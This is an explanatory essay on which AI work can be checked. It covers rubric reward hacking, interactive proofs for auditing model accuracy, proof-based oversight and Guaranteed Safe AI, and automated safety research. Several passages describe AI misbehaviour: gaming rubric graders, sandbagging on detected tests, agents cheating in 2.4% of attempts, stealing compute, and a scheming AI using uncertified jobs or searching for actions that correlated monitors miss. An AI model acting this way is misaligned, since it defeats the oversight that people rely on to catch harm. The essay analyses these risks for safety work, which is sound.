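Length alone didn't explain the damage, since cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the physicians' score. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer meets a disqualifying condition, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and the ordinary score to 35.0, both better than standard rubric training, but the physicians' score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

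*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the grader from faults in the rubric. Three stronger models rejudged criteria that a model had just started to meet according to its training grader. With a weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

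The rubrics were still flawed with a better grader. After a model was trained with the strong grader, judges preferred its answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding faults. Faults are harder to cover because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer could be wrong.

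Developers can make rubrics harder to exploit, but a language model still decides whether an answer passes, so the check isn't sound. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step. The paper also uses a second, stronger judge during training to measure how far the training judge overrates answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Artificial Analysis's later version of the legal benchmark gives no credit for a task if the answer contains any material hallucination.

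### Certifying a model's average performance

An auditor may want to check a claim about a model's average performance instead of a single answer. Suppose a company says its model answers 90% of questions correctly. An auditor working alone would have to grade about 10,000 answers to tell 90% from 89% with a 5% risk of error either way.

An interactive proof of proximity makes the company do most of this work without requiring the auditor to trust it. "Proximity" means that the proof shows only that the claim is close to the truth. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, describe a simple version, which might go like this:

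1. After the company has fixed its model, the auditor draws 100,000 questions at random.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and reports which answers were right.
3. The auditor confirms that the reports average 90%, then picks 300 answers at random and grades them herself.
4. She rejects the claim if any of her grades differs from the company's.

If the model got 89% or fewer of these questions right, at least 1% of the reports are false. As with the 300 passing software tests, the chance that her 300 random picks include none of the false reports is at most about 4.9%. In general, to detect an error of size g, the auditor grades a number of answers proportional to 1/g instead of 1/g². The company grades about 1/g². The same approach works for other averages, such as the rate of harmful answers, and for comparisons between groups of users.

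The guarantee assumes that the company cannot change the model once it knows the questions, since it could then prepare for them. It also assumes that the questions represent real use. If they come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them, even though she grades far fewer. If a public program generates the questions instead, she doesn't have to collect any. A lottery draw can then fix the random choices, so that the company does its grading once and any number of auditors can check it. But the certificate then covers generated questions, which may differ from the ones people ask.

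The third assumption is that the two sides grade almost identically. Under the simple rule above, honest graders who disagree on 2% of answers would almost certainly cause a rejection. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol that tolerates disagreement, but only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. In GDPval, experts' verdicts differed by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that much disagreement, the protocol could detect only errors larger than 58 percentage points. The method therefore works well for questions with exact answers but badly for contested judgements.

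Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, reduce the auditor's work further by using two competing provers. Suppose the auditor wants to compare two programs that predict how proteins interact. Both provers report the laboratory results for the same proteins. If they disagree anywhere, the auditor tests one disputed protein and believes whichever prover was right. A single experiment is enough if one prover is honest, but the auditor won't detect a mistake that both provers make. In the most precise version, the provers' work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

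### When a person is the verifier

Couteau and colleagues count disagreement between graders, but a person can also misread a simple check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for such mistakes in its guarantee. In its main example, a language model generates a conference schedule with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organizer repeatedly picks a requirement at random, such as one that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. Each time, the organizer asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organizer can use the model's explanations to decide what to look at next, but only passed checks count as evidence.

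Suppose the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check performed incorrectly, so its chance of passing any one check is at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organizer starts a score at 1, divides it by this bound after each pass, and rejects the claim after any failure. If the organizer accepts a claim only when the score reaches 20, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, however the model adapts its answers.

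Mistakes can also cause a true claim to be rejected. If the model always responds adequately, a true claim passes k checks with probability at least cᵏ. The table gives results for a schedule that fails one of its 20 requirements and for a test that catches a false claim at least half the time.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Chance that the person checks correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
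|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |

Random checking is a poor method for the schedule, because with 40 checks the organizer could go through all 20 requirements twice. It becomes useful when an error anywhere makes many checks fail, as in Freivalds' test of a matrix product. The test multiplies the matrices by a random vector, and a wrong product fails at least half the time.

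The guarantee is sound if the values of q and c are right. For the schedule, the random choice determines q, but c depends on the person's skill, attention and fatigue. The experiments used language models in place of people, so they provide no estimate of c. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for some combinations of task and model pair, but not for others.

### Does the check replace the goal?

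Optimists expect developers to make most work checkable, because companies will pay to prepare checks for any sufficiently valuable task and AI will make those checks cheaper to prepare. Critics object that preparing checks often replaces the goal with something easier to measure. For example, the parent of a feverish baby wants to know whether to go to hospital, but the rubric for grading the answer gives points for a list of sensible remarks. A model trained on that rubric, like a teacher paid for test scores, has an incentive to neglect whatever isn't measured.

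Developers can test for this by keeping a second measure out of training and checking whether it rises with the one used in training. In medicine, the second measure fell by a lot. In writing, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's work in nearly every comparison. Those judges were language models and may share the training grader's preferences, but the result suggests that the substitution does more harm in some fields than in others. The harm is probably greatest where one decision matters much more than everything else in the answer, as in an emergency.

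Substitution also affects which jobs get checks. *InclusionMed* sorts benchmarks by who needs the work and what skill it takes, and its final selection includes none designed mainly to help patients and the public. Of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country, 318 were in the United States. Developers who train on the available tasks will improve AI for American clinicians and administrators first, whether or not those groups need it most.

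### Which work has moved?

Formal mathematics has changed most, because AI now takes weeks or days to write certificates that used to take years. The same is starting to happen with small, exactly specified programs. Audits of a model's average accuracy could follow, though Couteau and colleagues offer only a theoretical framework for them.

Desktop tasks, patient records, insurance approvals and legal drafting have moved less far toward being checkable. Developers can now grade practice versions of this work automatically, so they can train models on them and compare the results. But a law firm that asks an AI system to draft a contract for a new client has no answer key, and a lawyer who writes a rubric for the contract has already done some of the thinking needed to draft it.

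Some of the prepared checks carry over to real work. A program can confirm that a quoted clause appears in the cited document, or that a test order went into the right patient's record, without having to determine the best contract or treatment. Such checks catch mistakes that are tedious for people to find. A lawyer still has to decide whether the clause protects the client, and a doctor has to decide whether the patient needs the test.

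## Where could proof-based oversight of AI apply?

Proof-based oversight means relying on AI only where a sound verifier has accepted a certificate, so where it applies depends on how much of a result the certificate can cover. For a theorem, or a new program that must behave exactly like an old one, the certificate can cover the whole result. For most software, it can cover only specific properties, such as that the program never misuses memory. For advice on whether to close a school, it might cover the calculations in the appendix but none of the disputed questions.

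### One software change in three parts

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to change its booking system so that it offers cancelled appointments to waiting patients by text message.

The agent first replaces the routine that searches for free appointments with a faster one. The old routine serves as the specification, and the agent proves that the new one returns the same list for every possible calendar. Nobody has to read the new code to check it, but any mistakes in the old routine count as correct behaviour.

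The agent then writes the code that sends the messages. Nobody has a complete specification for this code, but the hospital can name some things that must never happen. The Rust compiler can rule out most misuse of memory. A proof about access rights can show that a receptionist's account never reads doctors' notes, and a proof about information flow can show that the diagnosis never affects the wording of a message. A program that sends patients to the wrong building could still pass all these checks.

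The agent also has to decide who gets the appointment. If it texts everyone at once and books whoever answers first, it fills the gaps quickly, but sicker patients may be slower to answer. The hospital could measure how much slower in a trial run, but no theorem can determine how much the hospital values speed compared with fairness.

Proof-based oversight probably has the most room to grow in checking named properties, because people can reuse them. A hospital can apply the rule that no diagnosis may reach a text message to every program it runs, whereas a complete specification covers only one program.

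### Why share of work is not share of risk

Suppose the hospital estimates the risks of the change like this:

| Part of the change | Share of the code | Chance of a serious fault | Cost of the fault | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to patient records | 5% | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Rule for who gets the appointment | 1% | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Everything else | 94% | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 |

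Certifying the 5% of the code that controls access removes 82% of the expected loss, while certifying the 94% in the last row removes less than 2%. The 82% figure assumes that every request for a record goes through the certified code. If another part of the system can read the database directly, records can leak even though the proof is valid.

The table also rests on the assumption that faults are accidental. Suppose an AI system does 1,000 jobs and 950 of them have certificates. If it makes honest mistakes at the same rate everywhere, the certificates stop 95% of them. If it is trying to cause harm and needs only one job to do it, it will use one of the 50 without certificates, and the certificates may prevent nothing. The certificates still reduce the number of jobs staff must inspect from 1,000 to 50.

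A certificate also covers only the output, not what the AI system did to produce it. An agent could steal computing time to find a proof, and Lean would still accept the proof. A certificate doesn't control which of the passing answers the system chooses, either. Thousands of staff rotas may satisfy every written rule, and a system with a motive to do so could pick one that leaves a particular nurse alone with the drugs cabinet.

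### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal would extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with these parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

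For a controller in a chemical plant, the world model might describe how the temperature responds to each valve, and the specification might require the temperature to stay below 200°C. The verifier would then prove that the controller cannot choose a sequence of valve settings that breaks this limit. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers already write such specifications for robots, drones and medical devices.

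Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, which also has none because the specification must hold in every possible world. The proof about the hospital's search routine is close to level 5, since no fact about patients could make it false. At level 4, scientists prove that the model is a sound simplification of physics. At level 3, experts audit a model of causes and effects that may have been written with the help of machine learning. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. They rank specifications similarly, and the highest level encodes everything people might want in every context. The hospital's rule about access rights needs only level 3, a hand-written specification of a limited property.

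Below level 5, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000. The proof doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world, with the usual weaknesses of measurement.

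### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main criticism is that nobody has a world model good enough to support proofs about biology or society. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that one group of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of human RNA does, and the proofs would also have to handle quantum chemistry.

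People are at least as hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should prove safety for all of them. If the model for a delivery robot lets pedestrians do anything, including run into the robot, no robot that leaves the depot can be proved safe. If the model assumes that nobody steps out suddenly, a moving robot can be proved safe, but the proof doesn't cover a child who steps out suddenly. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asks how anyone could list everything that a manipulative AI system might lead a person to do.

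Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This works for uncertainty that someone has thought of. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict only the route it takes, while a safety proof has to cover every route. People must also be able to audit the model, and they might not be able to audit the AI system's own understanding of the world.

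Their most persuasive answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. Imperfect models can also be useful. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But a capable AI system might look for weak points in the model used to check it, which a bridge can't do.

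Another commenter on the same defence objects that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if we had a real guarantee. This seems wrong for a guarantee that depends on a model, because monitoring can show when the model no longer matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of monitoring.

Since 2024, progress on the three parts has been very uneven. Machine learning was expected to make proofs much easier to produce, and AI systems have since written formal proofs tens of millions of lines long. World models and specifications have advanced much less. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes a small demonstration. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated process turned what it had learned into a Python program, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.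 The proof covers the Python program, so a user has to run that instead of the network to get the guarantee. This method works well for a network whose task has a short, exact description, but it doesn't help with a network that gives medical advice.

Supporters and critics mostly agree about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, but thinks this is no substitute for work on AI safety, partly because a company that built only such tools couldn't compete with general-purpose AI. The commenter who asked about manipulation also asks what share of economically valuable work powerful AI could still do if people used it only where they could verify that an answer is right and that it is the only right one. The rough estimate that 0.5% to 6% of wages go to work with a sound check is probably too high for this stricter test, because it includes tasks like drawing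 up a staff rota, where many different answers would pass.

### Safety research that has a score

AI companies hope to hand much of their safety research to AI systems, so it matters whether anyone can check the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the part of this research that is easiest to measure in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests, and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 three to five benchmarks for each. Five agents at a time proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score for it.

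A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closed 60% on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scored (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05)^(1/3), or about 26%, compared with an ordinary average of 42%. The agents therefore gained little by neglecting one benchmark.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher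 $150, so the agents could afford many more attempts.

This is impressive progress on failures that someone already knows how to measure, but the scores are not certificates. Improvements from agents working on a single benchmark did not carry over to others. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) warns that benchmarks duplicate one another and that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test. A new kind of failure has no benchmark, so agents can't work on it this way until somebody notices it.

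The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, according to a language model that monitored them. In most of the 39, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Certificates could have covered some of the software supporting this research. The operating system kept the hidden test data away from the agents, and the evaluator refused any program that had changed since its approval. Someone could prove both of these properties, but not that the trained model had become more honest.

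### Choosing which research to do

The TASTE test by Baig and colleagues uses experts' opinions because no benchmark can score a safety proposal before anyone has done the work. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by a model. At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped every judgement made without strong confidence. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, whose ratings also had to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%.

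The 77% therefore describes clear cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's opinion says almost nothing about what another will think.

The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs at its highest effort setting, but on only 48% at a low one. All the other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

Some of the failures came from how the models read the task. Each proposal answered a question, and the researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well it did so. The models often focused on this anyway. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A reader of Baig and colleagues' announcement calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither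 the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

Some of the experts' labels are presumably wrong, so even a perfect judge would not score 100% on this test. On the same assumptions as for GDPval's graders, 77% agreement means that such a judge would score only about 87%. A model's score could even fall if it learned to see merits that all ten researchers miss, and the score alone would not distinguish this from poor judgement.

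*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in AI more generally, uses a later outcome instead of opinions. Models read summaries of papers and predict which will gain citations faster. Frontier models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. A fashionable topic can attract many citations without being important.

### A catalogue of AI research tasks

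The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Estimating how much of AI research is engineering and how much is coming up with ideas requires a list of its tasks. O\*NET, the US government's occupational database, lists only 15 tasks for computer research scientists, and the first is as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software.

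Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a much finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole job with little or no human involvement. These ratings are the opinions of a few researchers, and they measure how much AI does, not how well anyone can check it. Adding the likely checks for some of the work might give something like this:

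| Task | Best check likely to be available | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Tests, with proofs for small, exactly specified parts | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Repairing a training run that has gone wrong | Measurements within minutes or hours | Whether the repair harmed the model in a way nobody measured |
| Deciding whether to scale up a training recipe | The result of one expensive run | Whether another recipe would have done better |
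| Deciding which experiment to run next | Expert opinion | Most of what matters |

The tasks to worry about are those with a high automation rating and a weak check. A person reviews all of the work at a rating of 2 but little of it at 5, and the last task in the table has no check other than that review.

Epoch AI proposed the list partly because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. A list of human tasks can also miss some progress, since AI systems may advance by routes that don't resemble human research. For now, people have good reason to review AI's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

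### What has to cover the rest

A proof holds for every input its specification covers, whatever the prover's goals. For work without a certificate, people have to combine tests, monitoring, expert review and gradual, reversible releases. These can catch many faults, but their error rates are estimated from past cases and can change when the AI system or its users change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

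Even an excellent test record can go out of date. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without a failure, but other drivers could get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Two independent monitors that each miss 1 harmful action in 100 will together miss 1 in 10,000. But if half of the actions that one monitor misses are also missed by the other, perhaps because both use the same language model, the two monitors will together miss 1 in 200. An AI system with information about how the monitors work can search for actions that both will miss.

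Certificates can still limit the damage from unchecked work. The hospital can't prove that its rule for cancelled appointments is fair, but it can prove that the agent never sends more than 50 messages an hour and never deletes a booking. If the rule turns out badly, the staff will have time to notice and still have the records they need to fix it.
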